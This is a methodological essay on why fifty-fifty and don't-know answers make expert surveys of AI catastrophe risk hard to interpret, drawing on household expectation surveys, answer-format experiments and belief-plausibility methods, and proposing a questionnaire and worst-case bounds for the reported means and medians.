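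The method counts a 50 as uninformative if the amount was outside the person's range and leaves it unclassified if the amount was inside, so it can never find that a 50 is informative. The 64% is therefore just the share of fifties that people gave for amounts outside their own range. This is evidence because there should have been hardly any such answers. Of the 878 people whose first amount was outside their range, 17% answered 50, compared with 24% of the 353 whose first amount was inside it, where 50 can be a sensible answer. Whether 50 made sense had only a modest effect on how many people gave it.

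This comparison also allows a rough guess about the unclassified fifties. If people with no idea were equally common in both groups, about 60 of the 86 would also be uninformative, bringing the total to almost 90% of all fifties. But people who know little about shares may also state unusually wide or narrow ranges. The two groups would then differ, and the guess would be wrong.

Some of the fifties that Gouret flags may be sincere. For most of the respondents he could classify, the first amount was $1,000, the sum invested. Someone who expects at least to get their money back might name $1,000 as the lowest value. If they also think the fund could easily stay flat, they can sincerely give a 50% chance of more than $1,000. Gouret rules this out by assuming only a 10% chance that the fund ends at or below the lowest figure. Such people are probably rare, because few investors expect a share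 fund to end the year exactly where it began.

A more direct method gave a similar figure. In 2008 the Health and Retirement Study asked everyone who gave a 50% chance of a rise in share prices whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were unsure about the chances. Of 3,399 people, 2,124 (62%) said they were unsure. Their answers weren't necessarily uninformative, since some of them may have had a vague belief near 50%. Still, the two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it more credible that over half of the 50% answers about share prices were not real probabilities.

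Gouret found 90 uninformative answers other than fifty in the three waves, about 7% of the sample, and 49 of them were multiples of ten such as 20 or 30. He writes in his summary that fifties made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers, although the share reaches 74% among the 979 people whose answers let him fit a full probability distribution. On either figure, an analyst who looked only at fifties would miss at least a quarter of the uninformative answers.

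A few of these other answers could be misunderstandings. Someone who is nearly sure the fund will be worth more than $500 might say 10% because they were thinking of the chance that it would be worth less. This kind of misunderstanding can't explain an answer of 50%, because the opposite outcome would also have a 50% chance.

Gouret tested whether the flagged answers distort results by using each person's four probabilities to estimate the return they expected and the risk they saw. People who see more risk should want a higher expected return. In the 1999 wave, differences in perceived risk explained 11% of the variation in expected returns among the 247 people he could classify. The figure rose to 43% when he excluded the 42 uninformative fifties, and to over 60% when he also excluded the other 16 uninformative answers.

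This is weaker evidence than the comparison with age and illness in the 2012 study, because Gouret used the same answers to sort people and to estimate their expectations. An uninformative answer to the $1,000 question is nearly always 50% or less, which by itself pushes the estimated return below zero, so part of the pattern comes from the method.

In the 2016 paper, Gouret extended the test to people's expectations about their income and their future Social Security benefits (the American state pension). On each of the three topics, more than half of the fifties were far from what the person's own range implied, and so were many other multiples of ten. Younger people were more likely than older ones to give such answers about the benefits they would receive at 70, probably because they had less reason to have thought about it and had to look further ahead.

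### Fifties as rounded answers

Other economists attribute more of the fifties to rounding, and in Kleinjans and van Soest's panel model, rounding accounts for nearly all of them on some questions (see below). The economists disagree partly because they draw the line between a rounded belief and no belief in different places. Gouret explains that in Kleinjans and van Soest's model, a 50 can stand for a narrow interval such as 45 to 55, a wide one such as 25 to 75, or the whole range from 0 to 100, and only the last means "no idea". Someone who thinks the probability could be anywhere from 25% to 75% therefore counts as rounding, although most people would say that this person knows very little.

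The model also assumes that only 50 can be an empty answer. Under this assumption, any multiple of ten other than 0, 50 and 100 is within 5 points of the person's belief, so a 30 always means a belief between 25 and 35. Gouret's 49 uninformative multiples of ten contradict this assumption. An analyst who relies on it may estimate the number of empty fifties well, but will treat the other empty answers as real beliefs.

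Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, asked people why they had rounded, using a monthly household survey by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. In July 2024, respondents divided 100% among possible ranges for inflation over the next twelve months, and 92% of them used only multiples of five. The survey then asked those who had used at least one multiple of five for their main reason for rounding, and 2,174 people answered.

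| Main reason for rounding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The numbers are my actual expectations | 41.1% |
| To simplify the answer | 24.1% |
| Uncertain about the answer | 14.2% |
| To save time | 6.6% |
| Another reason | 4.1% |
| Not familiar with the concept of probability | 3.7% |
| Would have preferred not to answer | 3.6% |
| Not familiar with the concept of inflation | 2.6% |

Dovern and Glas looked separately at respondents who had put 100% on one range or 50% on each of two. They mentioned uncertainty only slightly more often than the rest, at 16.2% against 13.3%. Both figures are far below the 62% who said they were unsure in the American survey.

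Most of the gap probably comes from the questions. Someone who puts 50% on each of two neighbouring inflation ranges has ruled out all the others, so this is a fairly precise forecast and doesn't mean "it may or may not happen". The group also includes people who put all 100% on one range and never wrote 50. A German with no idea about inflation could spread the 100% over many ranges, and wouldn't be in this group.

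The follow-up questions differed too. The Americans had two options, so anyone who didn't believe that a rise and a fall were equally likely had to choose "unsure". The Germans had eight options. People with no idea could have chosen "uncertain", but they could also have chosen either of the two options about unfamiliar concepts or the one about preferring not to answer. Together, these four options account for 24%.

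The self-reported reasons may not be very accurate. Dovern and Glas measured each household's uncertainty by how widely it spread its probabilities over the inflation ranges. Those who said they rounded because they were uncertain were no more uncertain on this measure than those who gave other reasons, though people who said they weren't familiar with the concept of probability spread their answers more widely than average. Some people who had made up a number on the spot may also have chosen "The numbers are my actual expectations" because it was the most flattering option on the list.

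The surveys also differed in population and topic. The American survey asked people over 50 about the stock market, which many of them had no reason to follow. The German survey asked adults of all ages about prices, which everybody pays. The share of people with no idea was therefore probably different in each.

### Do experts do the same?

There is much less evidence on experts. In October 2005, as concern about H5N1 bird flu was growing, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed public health experts and technology experts before a meeting, asking for the probability that the virus would start to spread efficiently between people within the next three years. This question is closer to the AI question than most, because it concerns a single, unlikely event with severe consequences.

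In his article for Issues in Science and Technology, Fischhoff reports that the public health experts generally answered around 10%, with a minority giving higher figures. He mentions no cluster at 50. The technology experts, whom he calls "as smart a lay audience as one could imagine", gave higher probabilities. He favors the explanation that they noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high. Answers of 50 from technology experts who had no idea would also have raised the group's figures, but nothing in his account suggests this.

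The public health experts could base their estimates on past pandemics, whereas AI researchers have no similar record for advanced AI. Three influenza pandemics occurred in the twentieth century, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, which works out at about a 9% chance of one starting in any three-year period. An expert who knew this but little about H5N1 could still give a sensible answer near 10%.

Dovern and Glas point out that households that round tend to be more uncertain, while professional economic forecasters who round tend to be less uncertain. One explanation in the literature is that forecasters who give round numbers rely more on their own judgement, which makes them overconfident. So a round number from an expert can be a sign of confidence. But these forecasters answer the same kinds of questions repeatedly and later see the outcomes, while most AI researchers have probably never made a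 forecast that anyone scored.

Exact fifties made up at most about a fifth of AI researchers' answers in 2023 (see above), no more than in the American household surveys. No-idea fifties are most common among people with little education and weak number skills, which is some reason to expect few of them from AI researchers, who are highly educated and use probabilities in their work. However, the health surveys compared more and less numerate members of the public, so they don't show whether no-idea fifties disappear entirely among people with doctorates in machine learning.

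The AI Impacts question has nearly every feature that produces answers of fifty. Respondents enter a number in an empty box, the format in which Fischhoff and De Bruin found the spike at fifty. The question is about a single event, so respondents can't treat the probability as a share of a population unless they imagine many other civilisations. Most researchers also have little control over whether a catastrophe happens, although they have more than the average person.

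Education may not help much with questions about AI catastrophe. In the German survey, people with more years of education were less likely to say they were unfamiliar with inflation or probability, and more likely to say they rounded to simplify, but they were not significantly less likely to say they were uncertain. Similarly, a researcher may understand probability well and still have no idea what number to give for human extinction.

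We can't apply the figure of about 60% from the American surveys to AI researchers either, because the share of 50s that mean "no idea" depends on how many people sincerely believe 50% as well as on how many have no idea. Suppose 2% of researchers answer 50 because they have no idea. If another 2% answer 50 because they believe it, half of the 50s mean "no idea". If only 0.5% believe it, the share is 80%.

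A numerate person with no idea may also avoid 50, because they know 50% would be an alarming estimate of the chance of human extinction. They might write 5 or 10 instead, perhaps because they have seen those figures in reports of earlier surveys. These answers would be like the empty 20s and 30s that Gouret found, but harder to detect, since many researchers sincerely believe the chance is 5% or 10%. Such answers would barely change the mean or the median, but they would make researchers seem to agree more than they do.

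## Designing questions that separate the two

A respondent with no idea can write 5 or 10 as easily as 50, so survey designers can't tell from the numbers alone who had a view. They can learn more by changing the answer box, offering a don't-know option, asking a follow-up question or asking for a range. Each change has a drawback, usually that it takes more of the respondent's time or makes the results harder to compare with earlier surveys.

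### The answer box

Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested three answer formats on 5,366 members of a Dutch internet panel. Respondents gave probabilities for eighteen events involving the weather, flu, heart disease and death. A random third typed a number into an empty box, and another third clicked on a line running from 0 to 100. The rest clicked on the same line and could then choose a more exact value in a magnified view of the area around their click.

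The computer recorded clicks to two decimal places, so someone who aimed at 50 might be down as 49.93. Counting only exact values, answers of 50, 0 and 100 together fell from 31% of all answers in the empty box to 5% on either kind of line. This exaggerates the change, because hardly anyone types decimals. Rounding every answer to the nearest whole number gives a fairer comparison:

| Format | Answers of 50 | Answers of 0 | Answers of 100 | All three |
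|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 13% | 13% | 5% | 32% |
| Line from 0 to 100 | 9% | 5% | 2% | 15% |
| Line with magnifier | 8% | 8% | About 3% | 20% |

The plain line reduced answers of 50 by about a third. The true reduction may be smaller, since someone who aims at 50 and lands on 48 isn't counted as answering 50. The effect was larger among people with weak number skills, whose share of 50s fell from 15% to 10%, than among the more numerate, whose share fell from 10% to 7%. AI researchers presumably resemble the second group, so a line would probably change their answers less.

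Fewer fifties are an improvement only if better answers replace them. Bruine de Bruin and Carman checked this by comparing the probabilities people gave with what they did or reported about themselves. For example, people who think they will probably catch flu without a vaccination should be more likely to get vaccinated. The correlation between that probability and vaccination over the following four months was 0.27 for the empty box, 0.38 for the plain line and 0.31 for the magnifier. Most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference between formats, and the rest favoured the lines.

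If everyone who stopped answering 50 had picked answers at random instead, the correlations should have fallen slightly, and they didn't. But only about 4% of answers moved away from 50, so the correlations are weak evidence about the people who gave those answers.

Respondents liked the plain line at least as much as the empty box, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend it for surveys in general. But the line may raise answers about unlikely events. On all six heart-disease questions, averages ranged from 14.5% to 22.1% with the box and were 3 to 4 points higher with the line. On the questions about recovering from flu, which had the highest averages, the line gave lower averages than the box. The paper finds no systematic difference in averages across all eighteen questions, but the extinction question has a mean of about 16%, so the heart-disease questions are the closest comparison.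 A survey that switched to a line might report a rise in concern that came only from the new format, and it still wouldn't show which respondents had no idea.

### A don't-know option

The organisers of HENVINET, an EU-funded project on environmental health, argued intensely over whether to let experts answer "I don't know", and decided not to. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* (Keune, Gutleb and colleagues, 2012) describes the arguments on both sides. Without the option, more experts would probably answer every question, and if carefully selected experts couldn't answer, it was unclear who could. But some experts might guess, and nobody could tell the guesses from the informed answers afterwards. Others might abandon the questionnaire.

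The questionnaire asked experts how confident they were in research on, for example, the health effects of flame retardants. The five levels ranged from "very low" (less than a 1 in 10 chance of being correct) to "very high" (at least 9 in 10). At the workshops that followed, several experts said they had been uncomfortable because they couldn't indicate that a question was outside their expertise. One participant recalled, "I ticked off low when didn't know". Another had chosen "very low" on a question about human studies of a flame retardant because, as far as this expert knew, there were none. A third, who trusted the available studies but thought there were too few, recalled "maybe" choosing a middle level.

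These experts expressed a lack of knowledge or data at three different points on the same scale, without having to choose 50%. An AI researcher might likewise write 1% because there is no evidence of AI causing extinction, while a colleague writes 50% for the same reason. Looking for a cluster of answers at the midpoint would detect only the colleague's lack of evidence.

HENVINET's organisers defended their decision by saying the answers were only meant to start a discussion, which did reveal the problem. That defence doesn't work for a web survey of thousands of researchers, because their answers go straight into a published median.

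Offering "don't know" can also lose information, because people in a hurry may choose it, and so may people with a vague but real belief. Gouret thinks that little is lost in his stock-market data, because he finds it hard to see how someone who can't name the lowest and highest value of an investment could have a reasonably precise probability for it. That may be true of shares, but someone who gives no number for extinction may still rule out zero, as Lila Ibrahim did. It is sensible to offer the option and then ask the people who choose it for a range.

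### A follow-up about the number

In the Health and Retirement Study's 2008 follow-up question, 62% of the people who had given a 50% chance of a rise in share prices chose "unsure about the chances" over "about equally likely". The researchers who used the data dropped these people from their analysis. Everyone else got a second probability question, which the researchers used to work out what return each person expected and how much risk they saw.

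Gouret objects that only people who answered 50 got the follow-up, although many of the uninformative answers in his own data were other numbers. The 2008 procedure could exclude respondents who had no idea and answered 50, but it always kept those who had no idea and gave another number, such as 30.

The two options also aren't mutually exclusive. Someone who has studied the evidence and found it evenly balanced may feel unsure about the chances, and someone who knows nothing may say "equally likely" because they see no reason to favour either outcome. If a panel uses the same follow-up in every wave, its members may learn that a 50 brings an extra question and start writing 45 to avoid it.

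Asking everyone the follow-up reveals a 30 with no real estimate behind it as readily as a 50 with none, and gives respondents no reason to avoid either number. It seems to have little effect on the original answers. In the Dutch experiment, Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked a random half of the respondents to explain their number on six of the questions, whatever it was. This half answered 50, 0 or 100 about as often as the other half.

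Dutch respondents without a college education chose "No one can know the chances" for 63% of their explanations, and those with one chose it for 49%. An AI survey that counted this option as a don't-know might lose half its answers. Whether anyone can know the probability should be a separate question from whether the respondent has a view.

### Ranges

Suppose one researcher puts the probability of an AI catastrophe between 45% and 55%, and another puts it between 1% and 99%. If asked for a single number, both might answer 50%, the midpoint of their ranges. But the first researcher is making a strong claim by ruling out probabilities such as 20% and 80%, while the second rules out almost nothing and is close to saying "I don't know".

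Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, asked experts for ranges in a study of how much AI helps criminals and states carry out cyberattacks. They followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a procedure for questioning experts. For every quantity, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the real value lies between the two bounds.

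The best guess is needed because it may be far from the midpoint of the range. Someone with a range of 1% to 99% might think 10% the most reasonable figure, and using the midpoint would multiply their estimate by five. The confidence figure is needed because people mean different things by "plausible". If one expert is 90% confident in a range of 40% to 60% and another is 50% confident in the same range, the second is much less certain. A rough correction is to widen the second expert's range in proportion to the confidence levels, which gives 32% to 68% at 90% confidence.

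Under the protocol, experts first answer alone, then discuss their estimates as a group, then revise them privately. The organisers combine only the revised answers. In the cyberattack study, experienced forecasters also questioned the experts about their reasons. Murray and colleagues say that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of expertise. A survey could collect the four numbers without the discussion, but it would lose the chance to discover misunderstandings like those in HENVINET.

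Confidence intervals are also harder to interpret for extinction. An expert can be 90% confident that between 20% and 40% of attacks of some kind would succeed, because with enough attacks one could in principle count the successes. Extinction can't happen repeatedly, so its probability has no "real value" that could be found by counting. A survey should therefore ask which probabilities the expert would consider reasonable given the evidence. This question is vaguer, but it still distinguishes an expert who answers 45–55% from one who answers 1–99%.

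Ranges also work for events that either happen or don't. The European Food Safety Authority wanted to know whether certain treatments would kill enough microbes and parasites in animal waste to make it safe to use as fertiliser. In *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards* (Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues, 2021), eight experts each gave a probability range for each of 52 combinations of material, treatment and organism, then agreed on one range per combination. The agreed range for ash was 99–100%. For two chemical treatments of hides and skins, the ranges were 33–66% and 10–66%. Point estimates of 50% and 38% would have hidden how little the experts knew about either treatment, and that they were less certain about the second.

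For yes-or-no events, Gouret recommends asking for a range of probabilities, because his own test works only on quantities with a lowest and a highest value. He reports that Manski and Molinari tried this in an American panel and that its members were willing to give ranges. The main drawback is that ranges are harder to summarise than single numbers. A person with no idea can also write 45 to 55, so a narrow range doesn't prove knowledge.

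### Very small probabilities

The problem extends beyond answers that are too close to 50%. A researcher who writes 5% may also mean something far smaller, and the format of the question can have a very large effect on the number given.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. The 2023 report on the tournament includes an experiment with members of the public. As AI Impacts describes it, respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own probabilities in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was about 1 in 15 million, nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the 5% median when people answered in percent.

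If 5% was what people believed, they shouldn't have said 1 in 15 million, and vice versa. Most of them probably had no number in mind and relied on cues in the questionnaire. The experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the difference in answers came from the lightning example and how much from the "1 in X" format.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents write 5% when they mean a tiny number. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were failed attempts to express minuscule risks too. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have had more opportunity to compare AI with other rare dangers, yet their answers are similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody has repeated the experiment.

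These are good arguments against the idea that 5% is a rounded version of one in a million, but they are weaker against the possibility that some researchers have no number in mind and write 5 because it sounds suitably small. AI Impacts adds that even if the effect were widespread, it wouldn't be clear which format gives more reliable answers. That is true, but if experts' answers also changed by a factor of nearly a million, neither format would be measuring a settled belief.

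The "1 in X" format would still leave the problem of no-idea answers, since a person with no idea might write "1 in a million" instead of "fifty-fifty". It is also unsuitable for pessimists. Whole numbers allow no answer between 1 in 2 (50%) and 1 in 1 (certainty), so someone who thinks the chance is 70% would have to write "1 in 1.43".

A better solution is to ask for a percentage first and follow up only on very low answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe earlier research in which people who chose a point between 0 and 1% then saw that part of the scale enlarged. Fewer people answered 0, and the answers better predicted their attitudes and reported behaviour. In surveys on AI catastrophe, the extra precision would matter to anyone comparing the most sceptical researchers with one another, but it would hardly affect the mean. If a fifth of respondents wrote 1% and all of them meant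 one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by about 0.2 percentage points.

### Should experts be pressed for a number?

AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking researchers to guess. The first is that even rough guesses can disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The second is that policy rests on guesses anyway, and AI Impacts would rather governments used those of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It doesn't claim that the numbers are reliable, and says that they should often lead to more careful analysis rather than directly to action.

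The first argument depends on the answers being real estimates, and a researcher who writes 50% because they have no idea isn't expressing worry. If pressing people for a number produced many such answers, we would expect higher figures from the researchers who had thought least about the subject. In the 2023 survey, those who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is mildly reassuring, but the median can stay at 5% even if a sizeable minority writes 50%.

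In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a probability is the wrong way to express this kind of uncertainty, at least on its own. "P(doom)" is the popular name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Lohn illustrates the problem with the example of a die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

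Judging by the three sides you have seen, one of which has a star, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star among all six sides, so the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is ignorance, the share of the die you haven't seen.

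Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one, [C, N, I]: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is

p = C / (C + N).

This formula leaves out ignorance, so very different states of knowledge can give the same probability. In Lohn's example, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%. Likewise, [0.5, 0.5, 0] and [0.01, 0.01, 0.98] both give 50%. For someone who knows nothing, [0, 0, 1], the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the survey form requires a number anyway, the respondent will have to arrive at it some other way.

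Another rule for turning the three numbers into a probability is to split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, as the principle of indifference suggests. The expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would then report 49.9% instead of 25%. So two researchers who agree on everything, including how little they know, could report quite different probabilities if they use different rules.

Lohn's approach causes problems when an analyst has to combine several experts' answers. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, their answers are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Their agreement is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 on no catastrophe, which leaves 0.29 as conflict. Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%.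 Yager's rule, another standard method, counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. If both experts had instead assigned the rest to ignorance, either rule would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

Lohn acknowledges that having several methods with such varied results is an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts are independent, but AI researchers have often read the same papers. He offers a different method, closer to averaging, for experts who are not independent. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and that experts have less practice with them than with probabilities.

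But a survey can benefit from asking for these answers without combining them in any of these ways. Lohn himself wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability and to add two questions, about how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. AI Impacts could accept this without giving up anything, since its argument for collecting guesses doesn't require hiding which answers are guesses.

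Some researchers have no number and don't want to invent one. Pressing them for one adds no information about the risk, and the made-up answer then counts as much as a considered one. A policymaker would be better served by knowing how many researchers had no idea. Surveys should therefore ask everyone for a number, accept a refusal, and let people who do answer mark their answer as a guess.

### A model questionnaire

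The proposed questions below combine these ideas. A survey team should test them on a few researchers who think aloud as they answer before using them on thousands.

1. What is the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within the next 100 years? *Enter a percentage (decimals are fine), or tick "I can't give a number".*
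2. *Only if the answer to question 1 is below 1%:* Which is closest to your view? *1 in 100; 1 in 1,000; 1 in 10,000; 1 in 1 million; smaller still; impossible.*
3. What are the lowest and highest probabilities that you would consider reasonable? *If you have no idea, enter 0 and 100.*
4. *Only if you gave a number in question 1:* Which describes it best? *A considered estimate; a rough figure close to my actual view; a guess with no real view behind it.*
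5. How strong is the evidence that this will happen? How strong is the evidence that it won't? *For each: none, weak, moderate or strong.*
6. Do you think anyone can currently give a meaningful probability for this? *Yes, no or not sure.*

The first question keeps the empty box because a line would make the results harder to compare with earlier waves and wouldn't identify the people who have no idea. A team continuing an existing series should also keep that series' exact wording. The survey doesn't ask how confident people are in their range, which saves time but makes the widths of the ranges harder to compare between people.

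The table shows how an analyst might read the answers of five invented respondents.

| Probability | Range | Description of the number | Evidence for and against | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40–60% | Considered estimate | Strong, strong | Deliberate fifty |
| 50% | 35–55% | Rough figure | Moderate, moderate | Rounded fifty |
| 50% | 0–100% | Guess | None, none | No-idea fifty |
| 5% | 0–100% | Guess | None, none | No idea, but avoided 50 |
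| No number | 10–90% | Not asked | Moderate, weak | Vague belief |

A survey that asked only for the probability would count the first four respondents as having a view and the fifth as having none. Real answers will often be harder to classify. Someone may call their 50 a considered estimate but give a range of 0 to 100, either because they misread the range question or didn't like to admit they were guessing.

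## What simple treatments do to the results

Most surveys on AI catastrophe ask for a probability and little else, so analysts have to decide afterwards what to do with the fifties and the don't-knows. To see how much depends on that decision, take an invented survey of 200 experts who gave these answers:

| Answer | Experts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 10% | 25 |
| 30% | 10 |
| 50% | 40 |
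| 90% | 5 |
| Don't know | 20 |

### Keep, drop or recode

Three simple treatments give three sets of results:

| Treatment | Answers used | Mean | Median | Answers of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fifties, drop the don't-knows | 180 | 18.3% | 5% | 44% |
| Drop both | 140 | 9.3% | 5% | 29% |
| Keep the fifties, count each don't-know as 50% | 200 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 50% |

The same 200 people can produce an average of 9% or one above 21%, depending on how fifty-fifty and don't-know answers are treated. The usual margin of error for the 9% average, which allows for chance in who took part, is about 3 percentage points either way. The gap between the treatments is much larger, and surveying more people wouldn't reduce it.

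AI Impacts' published averages use the first treatment. This treatment assumes that everyone who answered 50% believes the probability is 50%, and that people who said "don't know" would on average have answered like everyone else. The first assumption matters more here because the 40 answers of 50% make up 61% of the sum used to calculate the mean.

Dropping the 50% answers as well assumes that nobody who gave one was expressing a belief. This would remove the answer of someone like Irving, who reached 50% by averaging a range, but keep the answer of a colleague who had no idea and wrote 5%.

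Counting a don't-know as 50% applies the principle of indifference, which gives each possible outcome the same probability. If the analyst distinguished three outcomes instead of two, each don't-know would count as 33% and the mean would be 19.8%. Either way, the analyst assigns a high probability of catastrophe to people who declined to give one.

The median changes less because half of the 200 experts answered 1% or 5%. Under the third treatment, 100 answers are at or below 5% and 100 are at or above 10%, so the median is halfway between, at 7.5%, which no expert answered. If one expert had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would be 10%.

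### Are don't-knows missing at random?

If the don't-knows were accidents, for example because a server had lost every tenth answer, dropping them would not bias the results, because the remaining experts would still be a fair sample. Statisticians call such answers *missing completely at random*.

*Missing at random* is a weaker condition than *missing completely at random*. It allows some groups to say "don't know" more often than others, as long as the survey records each person's group. Within each group, the people who said "don't know" must hold the same mix of beliefs as those who gave a number. The analyst can then fill each gap with the average for that person's group.

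Suppose that, of the 140 experts who gave a number other than 50, 60 had thought little about AI risk and averaged 5%, while the other 80 averaged 12.5%. If 15 of the 20 don't-knows came from people who had thought little about it and 5 from the rest, replacing each don't-know with its group's average would lower the mean from 9.3% to 9.0%. This correction is right only if the 15 would also have averaged 5%, which nobody can check because they gave no number.

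Don't-knows are unlikely to meet even the weaker condition, because people tend to say "don't know" when they know little about the subject, and surveys seldom record how much each person knows. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) gives the share of missing answers for each question in the Health and Retirement Study from 2002 to 2014. The share was 1.8% for the chance of doing paid work in the future, 15.7% for the chance that share funds would rise within a year, and 30.7% for the chance that such funds would beat the cost of living by 8% over ten years. Fifties were also more common on the one-year question about share funds (24.7%) than on the question about work (5.5%).

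Gouret found that missing answers in his data were related mainly to education. Younger people were also more likely to say "don't know" about the Social Security benefits they would receive at 70. He points out that leaving these people out gives the same result as assuming their answers are missing at random. He thinks it more plausible that many of them have very imprecise beliefs.

The choice affects his own results. Among people who gave a probability for the stock-market question, between 19% and 53% were at least 30 points away from what their own range implied. Assuming that the people who gave no probability were just as imprecise raises the figure to between 40% and 65%.

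In a survey on AI catastrophe, the error could go either way. Some researchers may have no view because the risk never seemed serious enough to think about, and they might give low probabilities if pressed. Others may be worried but unable to say how worried.

AI Impacts compared researchers who took its survey with those who didn't and found errors in both directions. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction. An analyst can correct for gender and place of study, which are often on record, but not for whether someone had a view about extinction, because there is no record of that.

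Calling a "don't know" answer "missing" suggests that the person has a belief the survey failed to collect, but some people who say "don't know" have no belief. An analyst who wants to describe only the experts who have a view can leave these people out without assuming anything about what they would have said. The analyst should then label the result with something like "among the 90% who gave a number". The average will still include people who answered 50% because they had no idea.

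### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who doesn't want to guess what the doubtful answers mean can let each one take any value from 0 to 100 and report the lowest and highest possible results. Economists call this partial identification, because the data alone give only a range and a single figure requires further assumptions.

If a share w of the respondents gave doubtful answers and the others average m, the mean lies between

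(1 − w)m and (1 − w)m + 100w.

The mean is lowest if every doubtful answer counts as 0% and highest if every one counts as 100%. These two means are always 100w percentage points apart, where w is the share of answers that are doubtful. In the invented survey, 60 of the 200 answers are doubtful, so w is 0.3. The mean of the other answers, m, is 9.3%, so the overall mean lies between 6.5% and 36.5%.

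Setting all 60 doubtful answers to 0 gives the lowest possible median, 1%, because they take the first 60 places in the ranking and the answers of 1% take the next 50. Setting them all to 100 gives the highest possible median, 7.5%, because half of the experts are still at or below 5%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the fifty-fifty answers. The table shows the results when only the don't-knows are treated as doubtful, and then when both kinds of answer are.

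| Doubtful answers | Mean | Median | Share at or above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 don't-knows | 16.5% to 26.5% | 5% to 7.5% | 40% to 50% |
| 20 don't-knows and 40 fifties | 6.5% to 36.5% | 1% to 7.5% | 20% to 50% |

If each 50% answer could stand for any value from 0% to 100%, the lowest possible median falls, and so does the lowest possible share of respondents who meet the 10% threshold. The highest possible values stay the same because a 50% answer is already above both the median and 10%, so raising it to 100% changes neither figure. The mean can move in either direction.

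The bounds are wide because they include very unlikely cases, such as all 60 people being certain of catastrophe. Ruling out certainty for each person separately narrows the bounds only a little. If every doubtful answer stands for a probability between 1% and 90%, the mean can still be anywhere from 6.8% to 33.5%. Limiting the group's average narrows the bounds more. If the 60 people would average between 5% and 50% after studying the question, the mean for the whole survey is between 8% and 21.5%. This range is only as believable as the assumption about the group's average, which the data can't test.

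### The argument that the 5% median survives dropouts

AI Impacts defends its median with a one-sided version of the same reasoning. It supposes that the least concerned 5% of respondents quit the survey early and that the least concerned 5% of those who finished skipped the extinction question. Their answers would all have been at the bottom of the ranking, so the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. The answer at that percentile is also 5%, so the median stays the same.

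The same holds for the question about dividing 100% among long-run outcomes. Everyone who reached that question answered it, and the true median would be at about the 47.5th percentile, which is again 5%.

Assuming that 10% of answers are missing is harsher than necessary for the extinction question, since about 95% of all respondents answered it and only about 5% of answers are missing. The argument shows that dropouts and skipped questions can't have produced the 5% median.

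However, it deals only with people who left the box empty. Anyone who had no idea and typed a number counts as having answered. We can use the 45th percentile to work out how many no-idea fifties the median could withstand:

- Fifties are all in the upper half of the answers, so dropping them moves the median down the ranking by half their share. If they make up 10% of the answers, the new median is the old 45th percentile, which is still 5%.
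- If the people who wrote them actually believe that the risk is close to zero, each fifty moves from the top half to the bottom. The median is then certain to stay at 5% only if such fifties make up no more than 5% of the answers.

For the general wording of the question, up to a fifth of the answers could be exactly 50%, based on the published figures. If a fifth were, and all of them should have been 0, the median would fall to what is now the 30th percentile. That may be well below 5%, because the 25th percentile is probably 1%. The quartiles are 19 points apart, and the likeliest pair of round answers with that gap is 1% and 20%. This is an extreme case, since many of the people who answered 50% surely meant it.

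The median is stable because many researchers answered exactly 5%, so the 45th and 50th percentiles are the same. If some of these answers were guesses, the median is stable partly because people chose the same convenient number.

The mean is more sensitive to the missing answers. It was 16.2% for the general wording. If 5% of respondents gave no answer, the mean for everyone could be from 15.4% to 20.4%, even if every 50% answer is taken at face value.

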